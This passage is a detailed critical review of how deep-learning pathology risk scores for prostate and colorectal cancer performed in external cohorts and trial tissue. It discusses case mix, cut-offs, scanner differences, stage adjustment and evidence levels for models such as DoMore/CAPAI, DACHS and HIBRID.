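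Spaans's group then removed or scrambled the variables that doctors had derived, such as grade and margin status. The clinical models' scores fell to about 0.50 when the values were randomised. Models that also used images lost at most 0.04 when the variables were missing. Images could therefore partly make up for an incomplete pathology report, but they did not improve on a complete one. Simple models had an advantage in the contest because 95 patients are very few for training on images, although teams could add public data. All the patients came from two hospitals in Nijmegen, so the contest was not an external test.

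### Feature extractors and training data

Grisi's group also compared four feature extractors to examine why some slide scores transfer to new hospitals better than others. Prost40M is a small extractor that the group pretrained on 1,888 prostate slides from Nijmegen and TCGA. UNI, Virchow2 and H-optimus-0 are foundation models pretrained on between 100,000 and 3.1 million slides from many organs. For each extractor, the group trained the risk model twice, once on Nijmegen patients only and once with the TCGA patients added. Each cell below gives the C-index of the averaged score without and with the TCGA patients.

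| Extractor | Nijmegen | United States | Belo Horizonte | Cologne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prost40M | 0.686 → 0.760 | 0.604 → 0.711 | 0.462 → 0.700 | 0.663 → 0.694 |
| UNI | 0.703 → 0.709 | 0.694 → 0.674 | 0.667 → 0.669 | 0.675 → 0.688 |
| Virchow2 | 0.717 → 0.767 | 0.742 → 0.675 | 0.707 → 0.707 | 0.701 → 0.735 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.688 → 0.671 | 0.629 → 0.651 | 0.631 → 0.563 | 0.648 → 0.686 |

Cross-validation on Nijmegen patients alone was a poor guide to how the extractors performed elsewhere. UNI ranked first there, Prost40M second and Virchow2 third. Virchow2 ranked first in all three outside cohorts, and its lead over every other extractor was statistically significant in the United States and Brazil.

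Adding 298 patients from TCGA to the training data largely fixed the Prost40M score, which had done no better than chance in Brazil. The score improved significantly in Nijmegen, the United States and Brazil, even after correction for multiple tests. Grisi's group suspects that the Nijmegen-only model had relied on correlations specific to that hospital, and that the mixture of laboratories in TCGA made those correlations less useful during training. The extractor had already been pretrained on TCGA slides, so the part of the network that learned from patient outcomes also needed varied data.

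The foundation models gained little, and the Virchow2 score became significantly worse in the American cohort (a drop of 0.067), even though most of the added TCGA patients were American. Grisi's group has no specific explanation. Some of the drop may be due to chance in training, which the bootstrap test does not account for because it treats both sets of networks as fixed. The results do not support the rule that more varied training data is always better.

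In Cologne all four scores improved, though none of the gains was significant. The group attributes the gains to Cologne and TCGA both having more high-grade tumours than the other cohorts. Only 22 of the 330 Cologne patients had tumours of the lowest grade, partly because doctors now often monitor such tumours instead of operating. The Nijmegen-only models did best among grade 2 tumours, and adding TCGA patients improved the ranking within grades 3 and 5.

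### The role of stage in four colorectal studies

In *End-to-end prognostication in colorectal cancer by deep learning*, Jiang, Hoffmeister and colleagues (2024) developed a slide score on patients from DACHS, a population-based study in south-western Germany. In *HIBRID*, Loeffler, Bando and colleagues (2025) trained a newer model on DACHS and tested it in GALAXY, the observational part of a Japanese study of blood tests after surgery. *An Explainable Multimodal Deep‐Learning Model Using Histopathological Image and Clinical Information* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Beijing team's model that combines slides with age, sex and stage. In *Morphology-aware deep learning predicts colorectal cancer survival from whole-slide images*, Khan, Gurcan and colleagues (2026) trained MorphContrast on tissue from a chemotherapy trial and tested it on patients from Scotland.

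| Model | Development patients | External patients | External result | Role of stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DACHS score (2024) | 2,271, Germany | 1,395, Australia (MCO); 565, TCGA; 197, Düsseldorf | C-index for cancer death 0.70; 0.69; 0.62 | Adjustment variable |
| HIBRID (2025) | 1,766, Germany | 1,404, Japan | Hazard ratio 2.31, high against low risk | Adjustment variable |
| Beijing model (2026) | 1,440, China | 1,370, Australia (MCO); 571, TCGA | C-index for cancer death 0.81; 0.73 | Model input and adjustment variable |
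| MorphContrast (2026) | 424, trial patients | 218, Scotland | Five-year AUC 0.678 | T and N compared in the development patients only |

For the two scores trained on DACHS, much of the association with outcome disappeared after adjustment for stage. In the Australian cohort, the 2024 score's hazard ratio for cancer death between high- and low-risk patients fell from 3.08 to 1.40 (1.09 to 1.81) after adjustment for age, sex, T, N and M, or to about 30% of the original association on the logarithmic scale. The adjusted hazard ratio was 2.30 in Düsseldorf and not significant in TCGA. Jiang's group attributes the TCGA result partly to short follow-up (a median of 1.8 years), and 29% of the TCGA patients also had no recorded stage.

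HIBRID's hazard ratio in Japan fell from 2.31 to 1.30 (0.99 to 1.72) after adjustment for variables including T, N and M, chemotherapy, and a blood test for tumour DNA four weeks after surgery. The blood test was a far stronger predictor than the slide score, with an unadjusted hazard ratio of 10.3. Among the 1,165 patients who tested negative (83% of the cohort), the slide score's hazard ratio fell from 2.1 to 1.08 (0.68 to 1.72) after adjustment for age, sex, T, N and M, so the score seems to have added little information beyond stage. It did add some in the 239 patients who tested positive, with an adjusted hazard ratio of 1.51 (1.06 to 2.15).

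The Beijing team came closest to testing added value over stage in external patients. It fixed its combined model and the models that used one type of data beforehand, and reports that the combined model had a higher C-index than the others in every cohort. It also reports adjusted hazard ratios of 3.60 in Australia and 2.00 in TCGA. These are harder to interpret than the hazard ratios for the slide-only scores because stage and age were already inputs to the risk score, so a high value may partly reflect how the network combined them.

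The Beijing model used tumour stage and the 2024 score did not, so the Beijing model's higher C-index in the Australian cohort (0.81, compared with 0.70 in nearly the same patients) does not show that it extracts more from the slides.

The Beijing team's intervals are also implausibly narrow. The team reports 0.724 to 0.737 for the C-index in TCGA, where only 86 patients died of their cancer. Hanley and McNeil's formula, used as an approximation, gives about 0.67 to 0.79, and the 2024 study, which had almost as many TCGA patients, reports 0.54 to 0.81. The Beijing intervals probably measure the variation between training runs, so they are not a sound basis for judging whether the model outperformed a rival.

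Khan's group did not compare MorphContrast with stage in the Scottish patients, but it did fit clinical models in the development cohort, where everyone had stage III colon cancer. A model of nodal burden, T category and grade had an AUC of 0.55, against 0.70 for the slide model. The clinical model's result is surprisingly weak, given how widely survival differed between the stage III substages in Guangzhou. The trial patients may have been unusually similar, or the clinical model may have been poorly fitted. The slide model's 0.70 is probably too high, because the group chose the model from 50 candidate ensembles using predictions for the same patients.

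In Scotland the frozen ensemble's AUC was 0.678 (0.60 to 0.76), clearly better than chance. FR-MIL, an existing method the group trained on the same trial patients, reached 0.677. The reported sensitivities and specificities are consistent with 152 survivors for MorphContrast but 149 for FR-MIL, so the two results may not come from exactly the same patients. TransMIL, another existing method, had done better than the single MorphContrast network in the development cohort (0.67 against 0.64) but reached only 0.56 in Scotland. As in the prostate study, internal results poorly predicted which method would transfer.

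### Cut-offs in new cohorts

Both DACHS teams set the boundary between high and low risk at the median score of their training patients and kept it fixed, so half of the training patients were above it. The 2024 score classified 46% of the Australian patients and 60% of the Düsseldorf patients as high-risk. HIBRID classified only 21.7% of the Japanese patients as high-risk.

A hospital with more advanced cancers should have more high-risk patients, which can explain such shifts. That explanation does not fit Düsseldorf, where only 2% of patients had stage IV disease, compared with 13% of the training patients. Surgeons removed the Düsseldorf tumours between 1990 and 1995, so differences in the age or preparation of the slides may have raised the scores. If doctors used the cut-off to decide on chemotherapy, the share of patients they treated could vary severalfold between hospitals even if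 the score ranked patients equally well in all of them.

### Why the same model has a different C-index elsewhere

A model's C-index can change between hospitals even if every prediction it makes is correct. Suppose a model divides patients into groups with five-year risks of 10%, 30% and 60%, and these risks are exactly right in two hospitals of 300 patients each. The hospitals differ only in how many patients are in each group.

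| | 10% risk | 30% risk | 60% risk | Five-year AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.75 |
| Hospital B | 30 | 240 | 30 | 0.61 |

About a third of the patients in each hospital have the event. The AUC is lower in hospital B because of its case mix. Most patients there have the same risk, and no model could rank them better using this information.

*CRUX* (2026), a lung cancer study that combines CT scans with slides, uses the drop in C-index between development and external patients only to compare methods. The researchers caution against treating the drop as an absolute measure of how well a model generalises, because their two cohorts differed in severity and event rate.

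Researchers can also estimate how much of a drop comes from case mix. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* describes a simple first check, which is to compare the standard deviation of the prognostic index in the two cohorts. A smaller spread means that the patients are more alike and harder to rank. The paper also describes two benchmarks:

- The model-based C-index is the value to expect in the new cohort if the model's predictions are correct. In hospital B it is 0.61. An observed value near 0.61 would mean that the model works and the patients are hard to separate, while 0.55 would suggest that the model itself is wrong for them.
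- The refitted C-index comes from estimating the model's coefficients again in the new patients. If it is much higher than the original model's C-index, the old coefficients do not suit the new setting.

The second benchmark has limited use for a single slide score, because a new coefficient changes the order of patients only if its sign changes. It works for a model that combines the score with stage and other variables. Grisi's group reports neither benchmark, so its results alone do not show how much of the change in C-index between cohorts comes from case mix.

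Case mix can also hide a real loss of accuracy. The Beijing model's C-index fell from 0.849 in held-back patients to 0.811 in Australia and 0.730 in TCGA. Only 5% of the Beijing patients had stage IV disease, compared with 13% in Australia and 15% in TCGA. The model used stage as an input, and stage IV patients are the easiest to identify as high-risk, so the wider mix should have made ranking easier. The drop is therefore more worrying than in a narrower cohort. In MorphContrast, the single network's AUC rose from 0.642 among stage III patients to 0.669 in the Scottish cohort, but that cohort had a broader range of stages, and the rise may come entirely from the easier mix.

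Changing the endpoint can affect a score's performance as much as changing the hospital. The 2024 DACHS score had a C-index of 0.70 for cancer death and 0.65 for death from any cause in the same Australian patients. The Beijing model also did worse on deaths from any cause, and the difference was largest where most deaths were from causes other than cancer.

| Cohort | Share of deaths from other causes | C-index, cancer death | C-index, any death |
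|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 17% | 0.849 | 0.830 |
| TCGA | 26% | 0.730 | 0.694 |
| Australia | 32% | 0.811 | 0.727 |

Three cohorts are too few to establish a trend, and the Beijing share is for the whole cohort while its C-indices come from the 289 held-back patients. Still, one would expect this pattern from a network trained on cancer deaths. Comparing this network's cancer-death result in one country with another model's overall-survival result elsewhere would be of little use in judging either model. The MorphContrast study has this problem within a single paper, because Khan's group excluded patients who died of other causes from the development cohort but describes the external outcome as overall survival.

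In the prostate study, Cologne's looser definition of PSA relapse dates relapses earlier and may include some patients who would never meet the definition used in the other cohorts. Grisi's group notes that a second reading rarely changes the classification. The Virchow2 score had a higher C-index in Cologne than in the United States or Brazil, so there is no sign that the looser definition hurt its performance, but the study can't separate the effect of the definition from that of Cologne's different mix of grades.

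The median follow-up was 121 months in DACHS and 22.6 months in GALAXY. HIBRID's results in GALAXY, the Japanese cohort, therefore mostly concern early relapses, whereas its training data included late ones. A score that identifies fast-growing tumours but cannot predict late relapse would look better in GALAXY than in a cohort followed for ten years. In TCGA, the time-dependent AUC of the 2024 DACHS score was highest within the first two years and then fell. Few patients remained under observation after that, so the fall could be a real weakness or just noise. Comparing cohorts at the same time horizon, with censoring weights, removes some of the effect of unequal follow-up, as long as enough patients are followed to that horizon.

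Effective treatment can make a good score look worse. Suppose 100 high-risk patients have a 40% risk of relapse without chemotherapy, and 100 low-risk patients have a 15% risk. A score that separates the two groups has an AUC of 0.66. If doctors then treat everyone in the high-risk group and lower their risk to 30%, the AUC falls to 0.61, although the score identified the right patients. In bowel cancer, this effect is especially likely to lower the AUC of stage, because stage largely determines who gets chemotherapy. Part of a slide score's lead over stage could therefore be due to the success of treatment that patients received because of their stage.

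Treatment also changes over time. DACHS contributed patients from 2003 to 2010, and GALAXY began in 2020. In GALAXY, patients and doctors decided together on chemotherapy, and those who went without it were more often old or frail. Loeffler's group reports that chemotherapy was associated with fewer relapses in patients with a negative blood test and a high slide score, but not in those with a negative test and a low score. Frailty could explain some of this difference, and the difference disappeared when the group analysed each stage separately, with fewer patients in each analysis.

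### Interpreting a good or poor external result

A poor external C-index can come from the model, the patients or the outcome data, and testing another predictor in the same patients helps to identify the cause. In the prostate study, CAPRA-S had a higher C-index in all three outside cohorts than in Nijmegen, while the best slide scores had a lower one, so the outside patients were evidently not harder to rank in general. Case mix may still have affected the two predictors differently, for example if PSA levels varied more in Brazil, but the simplest explanation is that the slide scores were less accurate outside Nijmegen.

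MorphContrast's moderate AUC of 0.678 in the 218 Scottish patients is very hard to judge because the AUC of tumour stage was not calculated in the same patients.

A good external result supports a broader claim when the new patients differ from the old ones. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, a systematic review, distinguishes reproducibility, tested in similar patients, from transportability, tested in patients with a different case mix. The Australian results for the 2024 DACHS score are evidence of transportability across countries and laboratories. They provide less evidence about scanners, because all of the cohorts in that study used the same make. MorphContrast had a harder technical test, with a different make of scanner and a much finer resolution.

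One external cohort may also include too few hospitals to show how well a score transfers. The Prost40M score trained only on Nijmegen patients had a C-index of 0.686 in Nijmegen and 0.663 in Cologne. It did much worse in the United States and Brazil, but if Grisi's group had tested it only in Cologne, they could reasonably have reported that it transferred well.

The review also recommends that independent researchers carry out external validation. In the prostate study and all four colorectal studies, the developers tested their own models. Even with the weights frozen, they could still choose which cohorts, exclusions and versions to report. Spaans's group limited that freedom in its competition by hiding the outcomes and accepting one final submission per team. Jiang and colleagues released the code and trained model behind the DACHS score, so other hospitals can run it on their own slides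 and compare it with stage.

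## A colorectal score tested in trial tissue and a national registry

A group at Oslo University Hospital developed DoMore-v1-CRC, a bowel cancer score based on tissue slides. The group wrote its analysis plan before testing the score on stored tissue from a completed drug trial. It later combined the score with tumour stage, and a team from Utrecht and Oslo tested the combination in Dutch patients who had received no chemotherapy.

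### Why trial tissue ranks above ordinary archives

In 2009 Richard Simon, Soonmyung Paik and Daniel Hayes proposed a ranking of evidence for tumour markers. A trial designed to test the marker ranks highest, followed by stored tissue from a completed prospective trial, if researchers analyse it under a plan written in advance. Registries rank lower, and ordinary collections of old samples rank lowest.

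Trial tissue has advantages over tissue from an ordinary archive. The trial protocol defines who could enter and what treatment they received, so a doctor's impression of a patient's outlook has less influence on treatment. Staff follow all patients on the same schedule and record relapses and deaths in the same way. The written plan stops researchers from trying several cut-offs or endpoints and reporting the best one.

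Simon and his co-authors set four conditions for this design. Enough patients must have usable tissue, and they must be representative of the whole trial. The laboratory test must give reliable results on stored samples. The plan must specify a single, fully defined marker before anyone runs the test. Finally, a second, similar trial must confirm the result, which raises the evidence from level II to level I, the same level as a trial designed for the marker.

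### How the Oslo group built the score

Skrede, De Raedt and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning for prediction of colorectal cancer outcome*, started with 2,473 Norwegian and British patients from four cohorts but trained the networks only on the 828 with clear outcomes. Patients with a good outcome had more than six years of follow-up without a recorded relapse or death from the cancer, and those with a poor outcome had died of it between 100 days and two and a half years after surgery. The group used the other 1,645 patients to choose among versions of the networks and set cut-offs.

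The score averages ten networks, five that analyse tiles at 10x magnification and five at 40x. Each network learned its tile features and its prediction together instead of relying on a frozen feature extractor. At each training step, the group ran 64 tiles from a slide through the network but, to save memory, used only eight to update the feature extractor. A patient is classed as "poor" if both sets of networks predict a poor outcome, "good" if both predict a good outcome, and "uncertain" if they disagree.

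The first test used slides from 920 patients in Gloucester, which a hospital laboratory in Cheltenham had prepared during routine diagnosis. The score's C-index was 0.695. But the Gloucester study had recruited only 1,036 patients, and the group had already used 970 of them in development. At least 854 of the 920 test patients had therefore also been used in development, though with different blocks of tissue. The result is evidence that the score works on another laboratory's slides, but not that it works in new patients. The group also used these results to decide to combine the two magnifications.

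### The main test in QUASAR 2

The main test used tissue from 1,122 patients in QUASAR 2, a trial with 170 hospitals in seven countries. All had stage III or high-risk stage II cancer and received the chemotherapy drug capecitabine after surgery, either alone or with bevacizumab. Adding bevacizumab did not improve survival. The researchers last changed their protocol on 18 March 2019, after scanning the slides and cutting them into tiles but before linking any slide to an outcome.

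The study met the condition about a written plan well, but the others less fully. The tissue analysis covered fewer than three in five of the roughly 1,950 patients enrolled in QUASAR 2. The Oslo laboratory prepared all of the trial slides and most of the development slides, so this was an easier technical test than slides from 170 hospital laboratories would have been.

In the planned primary analysis, patients in the poor class had 3.84 times the hazard of cancer death of those in the good class (interval 2.72 to 5.43). After adjustment for T and N categories and for lymphatic and venous invasion, the hazard ratio was 3.04 (2.07 to 4.47). On the logarithmic scale, about 83% of the association remained, compared with about 30% for the DACHS score in Australia. One reason may be that QUASAR 2 included only stages II and III, so differences in stage could account for less of the association.

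The adjusted model did not include grade, because the group adjusted only for variables that were significant on their own in this cohort. Three quarters of the trial patients had grade 2 tumours, and grade was a weak predictor. In the Gloucester slides, where a single expert had reviewed every grade, the score agreed closely with grade, putting 76% of the poorly differentiated tumours (those that look most abnormal) in the poor class and 76% of the well differentiated ones in the good class. The Oslo group could have checked how much the score adds to expert grading in the Gloucester patients, although it had used most of them to develop the score.

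The poor class included 52% of the patients who died of their cancer within three years, and 19% of the patients in that class died of it in that time. Counting the uncertain class as high-risk too raises the sensitivity to 69%. The accepted manuscript swaps these two sensitivities, which must be an error because adding patients to the high-risk group cannot lower sensitivity.

### Did the score outperform stage?

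The abstract states that the score "outperforms established molecular and morphological prognostic markers". The primary analysis did not test this, because the score was the only variable in the model. The claim is based on comparisons of hazard ratios, and the discussion more cautiously describes the score as on a par with N stage.

Even that comparison depends on which patients it includes. In the adjusted model for all patients, those with N2 disease (four or more affected nodes) had a hazard ratio of 5.94 relative to node-negative patients, almost twice the score's 3.04. Among stage III patients, the hazard ratios were closer, at 3.31 for N2 relative to N1 and 2.95 for the poor class relative to the good class. The adjusted analysis that the group reports as confirming the result in stage II contained only the score, because no other variable was significant, so its hazard ratio of 2.71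 is the same as the unadjusted one.

The researchers report a C-index of 0.674 (0.624 to 0.719) for the continuous score but none for stage. A rough C-index for N category can be calculated from the paper's group sizes and unadjusted hazard ratios.

| N category | Share of patients | Hazard ratio | Estimated share of cancer deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| N0 | 37% | 1.00 | 18% |
| N1 | 46% | 1.49 | 33% |
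| N2 | 17% | 6.18 | 49% |

Each group's share of the deaths is roughly proportional to its size multiplied by its hazard ratio. On that basis, a patient who died has a higher N category than a randomly chosen patient about 68% of the time, counting ties as half, which corresponds to a C-index of about 0.68. The same calculation gives 0.66 for the score's three classes, close to the measured 0.674 for the continuous version. These estimates assume that cancer deaths are fairly rare, as they were here. N category alone therefore ranked the patients about as well as the score did, and N combined with T category would probably have ranked them better.

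The evidence that the score adds to stage is stronger, because the interval around the adjusted hazard ratio of 3.04 is narrow enough to rule out a weak association. However, the group measured the added value with the category-free NRI, a flawed metric that Tian's group also used in gastric cancer. Adding the score's class to the substages gave an NRI of 61.6%. Almost all of this came from patients who did not die of their cancer, a net 58.3% of whom (52.7% to 63.8%) moved to a lower predicted risk. Among patients who did die of it, a net of only 3.2% (−13.2% to 20.0%) moved to a higher predicted risk.

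If every patient's predicted risk changed, the new model lowered it for about 79% of the patients who survived and raised it for about 52% of those who died of their cancer. It therefore lowered the predicted risk for almost half of the patients who died, though it may still have predicted a high risk for some of them if their substage was advanced. These results suggest that the score is better at identifying patients with a good outlook than at finding those who need more treatment.

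The choice of network made little difference. The group also trained Inception v3, a standard image network, by labelling every tile with its patient's outcome. Its C-index in QUASAR 2 was 0.654, against 0.674 for the purpose-built networks, and the confidence intervals overlapped widely.

### The same slides on two scanners

The group scanned the QUASAR 2 slides on two machines, an Aperio AT2 and a NanoZoomer XR, and ran the primary analysis separately for each.

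| | Aperio AT2 | NanoZoomer XR |
|---|---|---|
| Good class | 704 (63%) | 596 (53%) |
| Uncertain class | 136 (12%) | 130 (12%) |
| Poor class | 270 (24%) | 393 (35%) |
| C-index of the continuous score | 0.674 | 0.674 |
| Hazard ratio, poor against good | 3.84 | 3.39 |
| Adjusted hazard ratio | 3.04 (2.07 to 4.47) | 2.46 (1.65 to 3.67) |

The continuous scores from the two machines were strongly correlated (0.956), and their C-indices were identical. But the NanoZoomer scores tended to be slightly higher, which pushed some patients over the cut-offs. From the same tissue, the NanoZoomer scores placed 123 more patients in the poor class, an increase of 46%.

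Skrede and colleagues accurately describe this as a change for some patients near the thresholds, but many patients were near them. If doctors gave more intensive chemotherapy to everyone in the poor class, the choice of scanner would change the treatment of about one patient in ten, which the C-index did not reflect.

The shift occurred even though the networks had learned from development slides scanned on both machines, a total of 1,652 images of 828 patients. A separate cut-off for each scanner might have solved the problem, but the group would have had to set it in the development patients. The group recommended that specialised laboratories with standardised staining and scanning run the test at first. The results support using the score in a central laboratory more than on each hospital's own equipment.

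Other researchers could not easily repeat the test. A reviewer asked the group to publish its code and model weights, but the group declined because it was considering a commercial product. It said it would try to make the image data public.

### Combining the score with stage

In 2022 the Oslo group combined the score with staging information in a system now called CAPAI (Combined Analysis of Pathologists and Artificial Intelligence). The researchers grouped 997 patients from Norway and the UK by the score's three classes, whether the tumour was T4, N category and, except in N2 patients, whether more than 12 lymph nodes had been examined. They then used cancer-specific survival in these groups to define low, intermediate and high risk.

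This scheme divides 997 patients among 30 possible subgroups, an average of about 33 each, so chance could easily have affected some of the assignments. The patients came from two community-based cohorts, as did many of the patients used to develop the score. If the cohorts overlap, the score may have looked more accurate in them than it would in new patients, and CAPAI may give it too much weight.

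The validation cohort had 1,075 patients, also from QUASAR 2. High-risk patients had 10.71 times the hazard of cancer death of low-risk patients (6.39 to 17.93). CAPAI classified 41% of patients as low-risk, compared with only 13% under a grouping meant to reflect current guidelines. Three-year cancer-specific survival in the CAPAI low-risk group was 97.2%, similar to that of the guideline low-risk group.

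CAPAI's hazard ratio of 10.71 is not comparable with the 3.84 for the score alone, because CAPAI also includes stage. By the same rough calculation as before, CAPAI's three groups have a C-index of about 0.73, compared with 0.68 for N category alone. Tumour depth and the number of nodes examined also contributed to this gain, so the slide score accounts for less than 0.05 of it. A fairer comparison would be with groups built by the same method from T, N and node count in the same 997 patients, without the slide score.

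QUASAR 2 also provided the evidence for the score itself, so the 2022 result is not an independent confirmation. A chance pattern in these patients that favoured the score in 2020 would also favour CAPAI. The group had already published how the score performed within T categories, N categories and substages of this trial, and CAPAI uses several of the same categories. The risk groups were defined in different patients, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. In the ranking by Simon and his co-authors, the two papers count as evidence from one trial.

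QUASAR 2 also could not show whether low-risk patients can safely go without chemotherapy, because every patient received it. The 2020 paper suggested that doctors and patients could already use the score in decisions about chemotherapy. It argued that treatment lowers the risk of relapse or death by a fairly constant 20%, so low-risk patients gain little in absolute terms. That is plausible, but it assumes that the drugs work equally well in every risk class, which only a trial with an untreated group can test.

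### Dutch patients without chemotherapy

Dutch doctors give chemotherapy after colon surgery less often, which made it possible to study untreated patients. *Prognostic value of the combined analysis of pathologists and artificial intelligence (CAPAI)*, by Bakker, Franken and colleagues (October 2025), presents interim results for 453 patients from 65 hospitals. The researchers used the national cancer registry to find patients under 70 who had surgery for stage III or high-risk stage II colon cancer between 2015 and 2019 and received no chemotherapy, although they were fit enough for it.

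The team obtained the original diagnostic slides through a nationwide pathology archive. This was a harder technical test than QUASAR 2 because the slides came from routine diagnosis across the country, not from the developers' laboratory. But the team scanned the slides centrally, so the test avoided differences between scanners.

The next table compares three-year cancer-specific survival in the two studies.

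| CAPAI group | QUASAR 2, all had chemotherapy | Netherlands, none had chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 97.2% (95.1 to 98.4) | 93.7% (90.5 to 97.1) |
| Intermediate risk | 94.8% (91.7 to 96.7) | 87.5% (82.3 to 93.1) |
| High risk | 77.6% (72.1 to 82.1) | 60.4% (50.4 to 72.5) |

CAPAI separated the Dutch patients clearly, with a hazard ratio of 7.9 (4.1 to 15.2) between the high-risk and low-risk groups. The low-risk group included 47% of the patients. The C-index is roughly 0.72, close to the 0.73 in QUASAR 2, so CAPAI ranked patients about equally well with and without chemotherapy.

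The hazard ratios are for CAPAI as a whole, and the abstract gives no separate results for stage or the slide score. The Dutch study therefore supports the combination but does not show how much of its performance comes from the slides. The slide score put 147 of the 453 patients (32%) in the poor class, which is within the range found with the two scanners in QUASAR 2.

The difference in survival between the two studies doesn't measure the effect of chemotherapy. In each risk group, the hazard of cancer death was 2 to 2.5 times as high in the Netherlands as in QUASAR 2. If chemotherapy reduces the hazard by 20%, as Skrede and colleagues assumed, its absence would explain a ratio of only 1.25. Either chemotherapy works much better than that in these patients, or other differences between the studies account for most of the gap. One such difference is that patients joined the trial four to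 ten weeks after surgery, which excluded anyone who had become too ill by then.

The Dutch patients were also not a random sample of people who could have had chemotherapy. According to oncologie.nu, a Dutch oncology news site, the researchers assumed the patients had declined chemotherapy. Arsela Prelaj, the oncologist who discussed the study at the congress, suggested doctors may have withheld it from patients who seemed at low risk. If so, the survival of 93.7% may be too optimistic for the average patient with the same CAPAI result.

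The stage mix fits her concern. Among the 365 stage III patients in the Dutch study, 93 (25%) had high-risk disease, according to The ASCO Post's *Validation of Pathology-AI Integration Tool for Risk Stratification*. High-risk stage III normally means T4 or N2. In QUASAR 2, N2 patients made up 26% of the stage III patients with a known N category, and adding T4 patients with N1 disease would raise the high-risk share further. The untreated Dutch patients therefore seem to have had less advanced cancers than the trial patients. CAPAI accounts for these differences, but not for anything else that influenced the treatment decision, such as a doctor's overall impression of the tumour.

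Selection could also work in the other direction if complications after surgery kept some patients from having chemotherapy and worsened their outcomes. Age, general fitness, tumour depth and nodal status all predicted who received chemotherapy in another Dutch cohort, of patients with obstructing colon cancer. The age limit and fitness criteria in the CAPAI study reduce this problem, but a registry can't record everything a surgeon or patient took into account.

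The endpoint may make the low-risk group look better too. The researchers counted deaths among patients with a known recurrence, so they would have missed a cancer death if the registry had no record of the relapse. Three years is also a short follow-up, because some patients live with a relapse for longer than that. Only about 14 low-risk patients had died of their cancer by three years, which is why the interval extends down to 90.5%.

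Suppose 6.3% of low-risk patients die of their cancer within three years without treatment, as in the Netherlands. If chemotherapy cut that risk by 20%, it would prevent about 1.3 deaths per 100 patients. Skrede and colleagues put the death rate from chemotherapy at 0.5% to 1%, so treatment could cause nearly as many deaths as it prevented. If chemotherapy halved the risk, it would prevent about three deaths per 100, and many patients might want it. The decision depends on how well chemotherapy works in this group, which a study of untreated patients cannot measure.

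Bakker and colleagues had begun a comparison with similar patients who received chemotherapy, and an intervention study was in preparation. The comparison will depend on how well the researchers can match treated and untreated patients. Bakker said that CAPAI needs prospective validation before doctors use it, and Prelaj pointed out that this is also a European requirement for such markers.

Four of the authors worked for DoMore Diagnostics, the Norwegian company commercialising the score as Histotype Px, and several others held shares in it. ICT&health's *AI biomarker could improve colorectal cancer treatment* (2026) reports the company's estimate that better selection could spare up to 250,000 patients a year worldwide from unnecessary chemotherapy. That estimate assumes that low-risk patients can safely go without chemotherapy, which the interim results make plausible but do not establish.

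### HistoNav and QuantCRC

Xu, Fotheringham and colleagues (2026) trained a new model, HistoNav, on QUASAR 2 itself and tested it on patients from TCGA and from SCOT, another chemotherapy trial. Like CAPAI, it is a combined model, using age, sex, T and N categories and tumour site as well as slides. Its C-index in cross-validation was 0.592, even with stage among its inputs.

The group presents HistoNav as a tool for stage II and IIIA, but its training patients had a wider range of stages. QUASAR 2 contributed 709 stage III patients, but at most 98 of them could have been stage IIIA, because only 98 of the patients it contributed had the T1 or T2 tumours that stage IIIA requires.

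The main hazard ratio between high-risk and low-risk patients, 4.61 (2.78 to 7.66), comes from pooling all the test patients, including 225 held-out patients from QUASAR 2. In SCOT, the largest external cohort, the hazard ratio was 2.35 (0.83 to 6.61) and not statistically significant, with only 22 patients in the high-risk group. The researchers also excluded 258 of the 671 SCOT patients (38%) because their outcome data were missing or incomplete, instead of censoring those with partial follow-up.

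Xu and colleagues emphasise that 96.1% of patients classified as low-risk did not die of their cancer. In their table, that figure is for the low-risk and intermediate-risk patients combined, and the figure for the low-risk group alone is 94.6%. Neither figure is impressive, because the table implies that only 5% to 8% of all the test patients died of their cancer, so choosing patients at random would have given a figure between 92% and 95%.

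The SCOT results in the same table contradict each other. The table lists 26.9% of the patients who died as high-risk but only 4.8% as either high-risk or intermediate-risk, and the second figure can't be lower than the first. The researchers also describe HistoNav as an independent prognostic factor, but their table of adjusted hazard ratios doesn't include one for HistoNav.

The second project measured added value more directly. QuantCRC extracts 15 features from a slide, such as the amount of immature stroma and the density of immune cells within the tumour. Researchers applied it to 1,817 patients from N0147, a trial of chemotherapy in stage III colon cancer, and compared nested Cox models. According to CancerNetwork's *Deep Learning TME Analysis Improves Prognostic Discrimination in Stage III Colon Cancer* (2026), adding a blood test for tumour DNA to the clinical factors raised the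 C-index by 0.062 for disease-free survival and 0.044 for overall survival. Adding the slide features as well raised it by a further 0.018 and 0.022, respectively.

The slide features added information to a model that already included the clinical factors and a strong blood marker, and the likelihood-ratio tests were highly significant. The gain was modest, though, and may be slightly overestimated if the researchers fitted and tested the models in the same patients. As in QUASAR 2, every patient received chemotherapy, so the results concern prognosis only.

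## Prostate and breast scores tested in tissue from randomised trials

Researchers have also tested pathology risk scores in stored tissue from prostate and breast cancer trials. Most of these scores combine the slide with clinical variables, and few of the studies compare them with TNM stage. Prostate studies usually compare them with a three-level risk grouping, and breast studies with a genomic test or tumour grade. Trial tissue has the advantage of uniform follow-up, and because treatment was assigned at random, researchers can also check whether a score identifies the patients who benefit from it.

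### Building the prostate score

Esteva, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Prostate cancer therapy personalization via multi-modal deep learning*, developed a multimodal model (MMAI). Artera sells it as ArteraAI Prostate, which is now authorised in the United States. Their data came from five trials that recruited men with localised prostate cancer between 1992 and 2008. All the men had radiotherapy, and many also had hormone therapy. Of the 7,764 eligible men, 5,654 had usable slides.

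The software joins all of a man's tissue into one large image and cuts it into tiles. A network trained without outcome labels turns each tile into 128 numbers, which the software averages across tiles to get 128 numbers per man. Because the average weights every tile equally, a small aggressive area cannot dominate the result as it could with attention pooling.

The group then added six clinical variables: PSA, T category, age, and the main pattern, secondary pattern and combined score from the Gleason grade, the standard grade for prostate cancer. CatBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, turned the 134 numbers into a risk. The group trained six models, each for one outcome at a fixed time, on 80% of the men and kept 20% for validation.

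The comparator was the risk grouping of the US National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN). A man is high-risk if he has a tumour of stage T3a or above, a Gleason score of 8 to 10, or a PSA above 20 ng/mL. He is low-risk if all three values are favourable, and intermediate-risk otherwise. The table gives time-dependent AUCs that account for censoring and deaths from other causes in 931 validation patients.

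| Outcome | NCCN groups | MMAI | Difference |
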